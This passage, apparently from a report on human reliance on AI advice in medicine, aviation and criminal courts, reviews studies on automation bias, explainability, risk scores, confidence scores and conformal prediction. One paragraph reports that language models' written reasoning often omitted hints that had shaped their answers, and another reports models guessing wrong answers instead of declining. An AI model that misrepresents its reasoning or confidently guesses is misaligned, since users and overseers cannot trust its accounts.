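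Written cases favour the model, because somebody has already picked out the relevant facts and typed them in. On a ward the doctor has to find them, and she may know things that the model doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists some scans with AI predictions and some without, and varied whether they saw the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently do so. The researchers found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated it as an independent second opinion although both were based on the same scan.

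The standard in these comparisons is also demanding. A hospital that does not intend to let software work alone will want to know whether its doctors do better with it than without it. In Vaccaro's analysis, people generally did better with AI, by 0.64 standard deviations. The Swedish breast screening trial also found more cancers with AI than without, but there the software was mainly used to decide how many radiologists would read each scan, so not every decision about when to rely on it was left to the radiologist.

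### Judges with risk scores

Researchers cannot calculate Schemmer's two rates for judges, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Field studies instead compare what happens to defendants when judges have a score and when they do not.

In the Dane County trial in Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues studied just under 1,900 arrests. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment score along with the usual papers. The score had little effect on whether the judge required cash bail, or on whether defendants later missed a hearing or were arrested again. There was weak evidence that it made decisions milder for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. The 2024 analysis of the trial found that the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. It also found that decisions based on the score alone,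 or made by a language model, would have been worse than the judge's.

That result differs from most of the medical experiments. Largely ignoring an adviser, as the judge did, is sensible when the adviser does worse than the expert. But the trial covered only one county, and the score might help more where the judge holds no live hearing.

A Kentucky law that took effect in 2011 required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions, and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless the judge gave a reason. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. Judges set money bail much less often at first, but the share of defendants who were free before trial rose only slightly, and over the following years judges gradually returned to their earlier practices. Missed hearings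 and new offences also rose a little. Alex Albright, who studied the same reform in 2019, found that judges were more likely to override the recommended release for black defendants of moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Even a score that treats people alike can lead to unequal decisions if judges override it more often for one group.

Virginia used a risk score later in the process, when judges sentenced people for drug and property crimes, to identify low-risk offenders whom the state could safely keep out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But there was no detectable fall in imprisonment or reoffending, and racial disparities grew in the courts that used the scores most.

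The Virginia judges departed from the score most noticeably for young defendants, whom they treated more leniently than it recommended. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, so it counted against defendants in the score. Many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy, because a 19-year-old is less to blame and has more time to change. Counting such decisions as under-reliance would be a mistake, because even if the score was right about the risk, a just sentence depends on more than risk. A doctor who declines to operate on a frail patient with a high cancer score may likewise be considering more than the risk of cancer.

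### Why people misjudge advice

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that checking takes effort. Skitka suggested that people take the easiest route, work less hard when they share a task, even with a machine, and treat computers as authorities. Some of her results support this. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both omission and commission. But the aid did not make the work feel easier, and students who had it stopped watching the gauges without getting any better at keeping their symbol on the target than students without it.

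A heavy workload makes this worse. People neglect an automated system most when they have several things to do at once, as a pilot does on an approach or a nurse does with eight patients. Higher stakes seem to have the opposite effect. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people rely on wrong advice less when a correct answer is worth more to them. But 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used members of the public, often on tasks with little at stake. The mammography study and the airline simulations are a better guide to experts, and neither gives much reason to hope that experts with lives in their hands are more careful than the laboratory experiments suggest.

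Salience, or how strongly something attracts attention, also matters. A warning lights up or speaks, while people have to look for a gauge. When the warning system stays silent, nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look, which may be why cautioning Skitka's students about both kinds of error reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Researchers disagree about how much the position of advice on a screen matters. Missing alerts are a harder problem, because no layout can make them stand out.

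Users' first experiences with a system can shape their habits for a long time. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people watch a statistical model make forecasts. Those who had seen it make mistakes were less willing to use it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. In aviation studies, trust falls sharply after a machine's first failure and recovers slowly, whereas a long run without failures makes people careless. Chance therefore plays a large part in whether users trust a system. If a system is right 95% of the time, about 40% of its users will see at least one error in their first ten cases, so two doctors on the same ward, using the same software, could come to opposite conclusions about it in their first week.

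To decide whether to follow advice, people must also judge their own skill. A doctor has to compare the chance that the system is right about a patient with the chance that she is. People who overrate their own skill tend to reject advice that would have helped them, and professionals may be especially prone to this. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that members of the public often gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight, and their accuracy suffered. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography study had the opposite problem, because they did not know enough to recognise a bad suggestion.

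Experience corrects these errors only if people find out when they were wrong. Pilots in a simulator find out within minutes. A radiologist may not hear about a cancer she missed until two years later, if ever, and a judge cannot find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. When experts who lack this feedback disagree with a system, they have little besides their own confidence to help them decide whether to follow its advice.

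## Whether users need an explanation of the advice

If a doctor disagrees with a sepsis alert, knowing why the system raised it would give her more to base her decision on than her own confidence. Many people therefore want AI systems to explain their advice, and the European and American lists of what makes AI trustworthy both include this. But people use the word "explanation" for three different things, and a user can have one without the others.

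A *readable model*, such as the PSA's public table of points, is simple enough for a person to follow every step from the facts to the output. An *after-the-fact explanation* comes from a second program that describes what an unreadable model has done. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the example of a program called LIME. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME can highlight sneezing and headache as symptoms that counted towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For a scan, such programs usually colour the areas that most affected the result. A *justification* gives the person affected the reasons for a decision, as a judge does when she tells a defendant why he is going to prison. A defendant can use the PSA's table to see exactly how he got his score, but the table doesn't explain why that score should keep him in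 jail.

### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones after the fact. An explanation that matched a model in every case could replace the model, so an explanation of an unreadable model must get some cases wrong. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes one case in ten, and the user can't tell which.

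An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race. A second program might reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race, although the model never used race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race. Her objection doesn't affect the difference in false positive rates, which ProPublica measured directly. Images that colour the parts of a photograph used as evidence can mislead too. In one of Rudin's examples, a program marks nearly the same parts of a photograph as evidence for a husky and as evidence for a flute.

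The argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations of a whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true, for example that a patient's score would have stayed below the threshold if her heart rate had been normal. Rudin replies that such statements don't help users account for what the model leaves out. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. They would see this if they could read the model.

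Rudin rejects the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful facts such as age and criminal record. Her best evidence is a list of three rules that an algorithm learned from the Broward County data. The list predicts a rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences, and it predicts no rearrest for everyone else. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks enter each of 130 facts wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

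Rudin suggests that the law might forbid unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs as well. The case for such a ban is strong for court scores, and according to Rudin even COMPAS would be readable if its maker published it. The case is weaker for images. Rudin believes developers can make image models more readable without losing accuracy, but nobody has written a short list of rules that finds as many cancers as the software in the Swedish breast screening trial.

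### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued the opposite in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century and are still unsure why it helps. Trials often show that a treatment works long before researchers know the mechanism, and theories about mechanisms have a poor record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, but trials eventually proved them wrong. London therefore thinks hospitals should require evidence from accuracy tests and use each system only for the task on which it has passed them. Choosing a simpler model that misses more disease harms patients.

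Both sides can draw support from a well-known model of pneumonia deaths. Rich Caruana and his colleagues found that patients with asthma appeared less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved them. A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because of the low risk score could kill him. Caruana's team therefore preferred a readable model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London answers that the original model was right about who would die under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. He is right about where the error lies, but somebody first has to notice that the score doesn't show who needs care, and reading the model is one way to find that out.

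London also warns that readable models can lead people to mistake a correlation for a cause. For example, a doctor might read that a negative cocaine test raises the predicted risk of readmission without learning how to keep the patient out of hospital. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the same point about after-the-fact explanations. It argues that even if a model predicts well and an explanation describes the model correctly, this does not explain the disease.

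### Reliability without insight

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek set out a general theory of this kind, *computational reliabilism*, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), a paper about computer simulations. The theory builds on an older view in philosophy that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain the process. For example, most people can pick out their sister in a crowd without being able to describe how.

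Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medicine. They imagine an unreadable system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the system is reliable, its next results are more likely to be right than those of an unreliable system whose past successes were luck. The reliability of dose-AI therefore justifies the staff in believing that a dose is correct. Evidence of reliability comes from comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, and from checking that they do not depend on some accidental feature of the model. It also comes from the system's history of successes and failures and from expert judgement. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls the reasons this gives a user "defeasible", meaning that further evidence can overturn them. An oncologist who sees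 dose-AI recommend ten times the usual dose has such evidence.

Durán and Jongsma also object to after-the-fact explanations. If a second program explains the first, users need a reason to believe the second, and if it is opaque too, they seem to need a third. Testers can avoid this regress by checking the explanation directly. If it attributes a high score to heart rate, they can change the heart rate and see whether the score changes. But users then trust the explanation because of its test results, and reliabilists recommend trusting the model itself on the same basis.

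Readable models avoid the regress because they need no second program to explain them. Durán and Jongsma reply that insisting on readable models may defeat the purpose of using AI. Their objection is plausible for scans but not for bail scores, where a model with three rules did as well as one that used 130 facts.

### What a good record leaves out

Durán and Pozzi accept that the theory has weaknesses. A cancer system that is usually right still counts as reliable after it tells a patient with a tumour that he is healthy, and it is unclear whether his doctors may go on relying on it as before. Their definition is part of the problem, because it requires a reliable algorithm to give valid results only "more often than not", which is far too low a standard for chemotherapy. The rate users need depends on how much harm an error would do, as with the action threshold. A second weakness is that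 users rarely have every kind of evidence, so they may give too much weight to the few kinds they have. A hospital might have excellent accuracy figures for dose-AI but no record of how it has failed elsewhere.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, question the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way every year, but people design algorithms and can change them. Even an algorithm that never changes can go out of date. They imagine a system that has learned to diagnose more serious cancers in patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the system does not change, and some patients have surgery they do not need. The hospital may never find out, because a patient who recovers from a needless operation looks like a success. If doctors could see that the system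 was using the postcode, one of them might remember that the factory had closed.

Véliz and colleagues also point out that a recommendation can contain value judgements. A recommendation of chemotherapy, for example, may be based on valuing a longer life over a less painful one. If neither the doctor nor the patient can see this, they cannot ask whether the patient agrees.

Durán and Jongsma would partly accept this, since they claim only that a reliable system justifies a belief, which leaves open what to do about it. Suppose a reliable system detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. For safety's sake, one doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. No fact about the algorithm could settle which doctor is right. Durán and Jongsma conclude that patients need to hear about the risks and the alternatives more than about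 how the software works.

### What explanations do to reliance

An explanation helps a user only if it improves her decisions. Early experiments suggested that explanations did this, but in most of them the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. In such a test, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their scores, whether or not it helps them think.

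In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments with 1,626 people in which the AI was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for the law test. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone. People who also saw the AI's explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by experts did not significantly improve the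 results either.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw an explanation did about five percentage points better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, which may be why the explanations did no harm there. When asked how they had used the AI, 17% of participants on the reviews said they checked its reasoning using the explanations, compared with only 2% on the law test, where checking an argument takes work.

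*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test, in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing failure. Some of the advice came from a model that researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw the chest X-ray with the areas that influenced the model marked. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

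| Clinicians' accuracy | Advice alone | Advice with marked image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points, and adding marked images reduced that loss by only about two points, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the images did reveal the model's fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to notice the marks on the bones, realise that bone density has no bearing on pneumonia, and then make a diagnosis without relying on the advice she had just read.

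Other medical studies are hardly more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw marked images, but the second increase was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but all the advice in that study was correct, so it did not test whether explanations help users reject incorrect advice.

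### Language models that give reasons and sources

A language model can explain its advice in paragraphs that read like a colleague's reasoning, which makes the advice more persuasive. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People rejected wrong answers more often when the model gave a source they could check, or when its explanation contained an inconsistency they could notice.

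The written reasoning may also be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's about 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and that techniques for looking inside a model can mislead if people use them wrongly.

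A doctor can use the reasons given for a model's advice even if they don't describe how the model works. Suppose a chatbot recommends a lower dose of a drug, and the stated reason is that the patient's kidneys are failing. The doctor can check the kidney results and the dosing guidance, and if both support the advice, it doesn't matter to her patient how the model arrived at it. An engineer who wants to predict whether the model will make the same recommendation next week does need to know how it produced this one.

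Cited sources help in the same way, if the doctor opens them. Karnatak and colleagues argue that a citation alone is not enough, because a real source may not support the claim. Users must be able to see which passage supports which claim, and to challenge the answer when the passage doesn't support it. If a doctor gets a link to a 60-page guideline, she has to find the relevant line herself, so she will probably take the answer on trust. She can check a dose in seconds if the link goes straight to the line that gives it.

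### A secret score at sentencing

A judge needs more than accurate advice, because a court owes the defendant reasons. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that reportedly distinguished criminals from other people by their faces with 95% accuracy. Even if that figure were right, a judge who imprisoned someone because of the shape of his nose would deny him a fair hearing, since the prediction contains no reason for punishment that anyone could put to him.

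In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how much a court must disclose about a risk score. Eric Loomis, who was charged in connection with a drive-by shooting, denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge cited the scores among his reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

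Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process for three reasons. He could not challenge the score's accuracy, because Northpointe treated its weighting of the facts as a trade secret. The score described groups of offenders, whereas he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case. It also took account of his sex. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

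The Wisconsin court did limit the use of the scores. Judges may consider them when deciding, for instance, whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison or what conditions to set for probation. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

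- the company keeps its method of calculating the scores secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether they rate too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's own population;
- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warnings give judges reasons to doubt a score but no guidance on how far to discount it. They also omit that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, a fact Rudin thinks judges miss. Shirley Abrahamson, one of the justices, complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

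Requiring independent reasons protects defendants better, but it makes the score's role hard to understand. If the score changes the sentence, part of the sentence rests on something the defendant cannot examine, and if it changes nothing, the judge could do without it. The score could confirm the judge's own view, as a second doctor's opinion might, but that confirmation adds little if it rests on the same facts. Because COMPAS's weights are secret, a judge worried by a long criminal record cannot tell how far the score is counting the same record again.

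Being able to check the answers on the form is useful because long forms often contain mistakes, but a defendant who finds an error cannot tell whether it changed his score. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes showing that a model is reliable from letting people contest what it produces about them. Judging reliability takes statistical training that most people affected by a model do not have. A validation study can satisfy the court without giving the defendant anything he can dispute. With the PSA, if a conviction was listed by mistake, his lawyer can recalculate the score without it and show the judge the difference.

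### What pilots, doctors and judges need

A pilot has no use for an explanation during an emergency. The collision avoidance system gives an order without a reason, and reading a reason would use up the seconds she has. She needs to understand the system beforehand. If she knows that it coordinates with the other aircraft, she knows why she must never do the opposite of what it advises. The Tupolev crew over Überlingen had a manual that gave them misleading guidance. Investigators and engineers need a fuller explanation, which they can get because the system follows written rules.

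The most useful explanation lets a doctor find a mistake in the few minutes she usually has. If a sepsis alert shows that the score rose mainly because of a fast heart rate, and she knows the patient has just come back from physiotherapy, she can discount the alert. Marks on a scan help her much less, because she has to read the scan herself to know whether they make sense. If an explanation would take as long to check as the case itself, the hospital may do better to leave it out and tell her how often the system is wrong about patients like hers. She can justify a treatment to her patient without describing the software, as long as she can tell him what the treatment is likely to do for him and what his other options are.

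A judge needs a tool that she can understand and that the defendant can challenge. Making bail and sentencing scores understandable seems to reduce their accuracy little or not at all. The judge must also give reasons that would support her decision even if the score were wrong, and she should do the same when she departs from the score. Lumbroso notes that Virginia did not require judges to record their reasons for departing in a form that others could assess. Economists found the racial pattern in judges' use of discretion only when they analysed the sentences years later.

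## How confidence scores and the order of work affect reliance

Even without explaining an alert, a hospital can tell the doctor how uncertain the alert is. The system can attach a probability to its advice, list several possible answers, or give no answer and leave the case to her. The hospital can also choose whether she sees the advice before or after she has made up her own mind. These choices affect how often she follows wrong advice, and none of them requires her to understand the software.

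### Showing a probability

A calibrated probability is useful to a doctor because she can compare it with the probability at which she would act. Zhang, reviewing earlier experiments, reports that showing people a model's uncertainty about a recommendation has repeatedly helped them decide when to follow it. But AI systems are often wrong with high confidence, and a high score probably makes a bad suggestion more persuasive.

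Knowing when to doubt the system doesn't always lead to better decisions. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, people predicted strangers' incomes and followed the AI more readily when its confidence was high. Seeing the confidence scores didn't make their final predictions more accurate, perhaps because they knew too little to do better when the AI was unsure.

Doctors find it hard to judge an AI's advice unaided. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* describes a study of 20 physicians in Japan, half of whom were also asked to judge whether to trust the AI. These ten judged correctly in 61.5% of cases. Their diagnosis was right 54.5% of the time when they judged the AI correctly and 20.8% of the time when they misjudged it. Overall, they diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for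 the other ten physicians, a difference that chance could explain. Telling doctors to think about whether to trust a system seems to achieve little unless they also get information that helps them decide.

### A set of possible answers

A model's confidence scores often don't match how often its answers are right. *Conformal prediction* turns these scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the user chooses. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual method, which works with any model and needs only some past cases it was not trained on.

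Suppose a system reads chest X-rays and divides its probability among pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A hospital wants sets of diagnoses that contain the right one 80% of the time, and it knows the diagnoses of nine past patients.

1. For each of the nine, staff look up the probability that the system gave to the correct diagnosis and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the truth would have surprised the system. Say the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
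2. They add one to the number of patients and multiply by the chosen rate, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-lowest score, 0.70, becomes the cut-off.
3. For each new patient, they list every diagnosis with a score of 0.70 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the system gives a probability of at least 30%.

If the system gives a new patient 85% for pneumonia, 10% for heart failure and 5% for chronic lung disease, the doctor sees only "pneumonia". If it gives 45%, 35% and 20%, she sees "pneumonia or heart failure" and can tell from the longer list that the system is unsure.

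The method works because, if the new patient resembles the other nine, his score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when staff rank all ten scores. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and whenever it is, his true diagnosis is on the list. This holds even for a bad model, though its lists are longer.

However, the new patient must resemble the old ones. Statisticians call this condition *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would make no difference. If the hospital starts to admit sicker patients, the 80% figure no longer holds, and the doctor will see no warning on her screen.

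### What the guarantee leaves open

The 80% is an average over patients, so it can hide failures in a small group, such as transplant patients. Hullman and colleagues find that some applied papers still describe it as "personalized".

Single-item lists are also easy to misread. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that the method doesn't guarantee how accurate these lists are as a group. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis, which is correct for 400 of them, and the other 500 get longer lists that always include the correct diagnosis. The system would meet a 90% guarantee, yet one in five of the answers that look certain would be wrong. In practice, single answers are usually more accurate than the rest, but that depends on the model, not the guarantee.

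The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of past patients a hospital might have used. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that the guarantee may therefore encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few past patients. If many hospitals each followed the steps above with nine patients, about one in 14 would get lists that contained the right diagnosis less than 60% of the time. With a thousand patients, nearly all would get lists that contained it 77% to 83% of the time.

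Guaranteeing a very high rate requires many cases. Nine patients are too few for a useful 95% guarantee, because the calculation calls for a tenth score, and without it the list must name every diagnosis to be safe. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested a related method for limiting the most harmful errors on three medical imaging tasks. The method could certify a limit of 5% for two of the tasks but a limit of 1% for none, because there were too few severe cases to support such a claim even if the system had made no mistakes on them.

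A list of diagnoses also doesn't show which is most likely, and it may leave out an unlikely condition that would be deadly if the doctor missed it. If sepsis has a probability of 6%, the list will probably omit it, even though a doctor whose threshold for treatment is 4.8% should treat it. The probability would be more useful to her for decisions like this.

### What people do with a list

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 online participants one of three tasks, such as naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second. Some worked alone, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal list. On all three tasks, people with conformal lists were more accurate than people with fixed lists of three, although both kinds of list contained the correct answer about equally often.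 When identifying the emotion in a comment, people were right 59% of the time with conformal lists and 55% with fixed lists. But the model's first choice was right 67% of the time on that task, so people using its lists did worse than the model alone. The lists did not consistently save time.

How much a list helps depends heavily on its length. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), an experiment with 600 people, found that conformal lists were no better than a single suggestion on easy photographs but helped with some hard ones that the researchers had blurred or otherwise degraded. With lists of about 30 labels, people got 45% of these hard photographs right, compared with 17% with a single suggestion and 24% without help. With lists of about 90 labels, people did no better than those without help.

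If a system produces longer lists for one group of patients, doctors may serve that group worse. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) raises this problem based on further online experiments. The lists may also include items that doctors would never have considered. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal lists for images of cervical cells with labels from several experts. The lists reliably included the right class but often added unlikely ones.

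### Leaving the case to a person

A system can also withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong. Hospitals that estimate the benefit of this from past records usually assume that doctors will then decide as they would without the system. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in an online survey of 259 clinicians, who diagnosed patients with breathing failure and chose their treatment.

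The researchers picked out 28 predictions on which their model was nearly always wrong. On those, clinicians working alone were right 66% of the time, and clinicians who saw the wrong predictions were right 56% of the time. When the screen instead showed "the model defers to you", accuracy recovered to 64%. But these clinicians made different mistakes from those who had no AI. They gave fewer unnecessary treatments and missed about 35% more of the necessary ones.

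Some may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, although they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it. They also saw the model's predictions for other possible diagnoses, which may have drawn their attention away from the missing prediction. Near-equal accuracy can hide real harm, because a patient with pneumonia who goes without antibiotics usually suffers more than a patient who takes them needlessly.

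The experiment also gave the system an advantage it would not have in a hospital, because the researchers knew the right answers and chose by hand which predictions to hide. A real system has to detect its own likely errors and will sometimes show a wrong prediction with high confidence.

### How often language models guess

A general-purpose language model can signal doubt by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts marks for wrong answers. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high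 effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model does not answer correctly, not of all the answers it gives. Suppose one model knows the answer to 70 questions in 100 and guesses wrongly on half of the rest. It gives 85 answers, and 15 of them, about 18%, are wrong. A second model knows only 50 answers but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, so it gives 52 answers, and 2 of them, about 4%, are wrong. A doctor who cannot check a dose is safer with the second model, although she will have to look up nearly half her questions elsewhere. A low rate also does not measure how much a model knows. In the standings on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, which predate GPT-6.2 Astra, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%.

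Medical questions often have several plausible answers, so a good reply would keep the alternatives open. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), a trade magazine, describes an April 2026 study in which models were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possibilities. A doctor who consults such a model early, with only a few of the test results, may get a single firm answer when she most needs the list.

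Hedged wording can reduce overreliance on AI. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had about 400 people answer medical questions with the help of an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could be due to chance. People still accepted some wrong answers that were hedged. Hedging helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

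### Thinking before seeing the advice

A designer can leave the advice unchanged and make people work on the problem first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with about 200 online participants, who chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

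Compared with showing advice and an explanation at once, these designs significantly reduced over-reliance, though they did not eliminate it. They helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't. They also take more time, since the user has to wait or decide twice. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so if a hospital lets its doctors choose their own software, they could easily pick the design that protects patients least.

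The evidence since then is mixed. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a 2026 study in which nearly 800 laypeople, medical students and physicians diagnosed skin conditions. Both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found little harm in showing the AI's advice first. They gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI, and 85% when they saw the AI's advice first. The last two scores did not differ significantly overall, but the AI-first group scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. That group took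 about ten and a half minutes per case, about a minute less than the group that answered first, but the time difference was significant only after the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions. Nearly all the doctors in both groups enjoyed using the system, so people don't always dislike having to think first.

The accuracy of the AI in the doctors' trial helps reconcile the two studies. It scored nearly 90% on its own, and the researchers had not planted errors in its advice, so a doctor who deferred to it usually did better. Seeing the advice first does harm when the advice is wrong, but a trial with a very accurate system includes few such cases, so they barely affect the average score.

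In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, at least some participants answered before they saw the AI's advice. This research may therefore understate how much people over-rely on software that shows its answer right away.

### Advice that arrives during the work

Pilots diverting to another airport usually have minutes rather than seconds to decide, so designers have more freedom than with a collision warning. Zhang and colleagues put 32 professional pilots through simulated emergencies. In one, the AI rated Hanover as the best airport to divert to because it did not account for heavy traffic there. One group of pilots got a recommendation once the emergency began. Two groups saw hints throughout the flight about problems at nearby airports, such as a short runway or bad weather, and one of these groups also got a recommendation at the end. A fourth group saw only a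 table of data.

Pilots who got only the recommendation chose Hanover significantly more often than those with the plain table, and those who had hints fell in between. The recommendation didn't save time compared with the hints, because pilots had to work backwards to see why the system had made it. In another emergency, it sped up decisions for pilots who also had hints, since by then they had a plan and the recommendation confirmed it. Each group was small, but the result suggests that a recommendation does less harm when it comes after pilots have reasoned for themselves.

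### Sorting easy cases from hard ones

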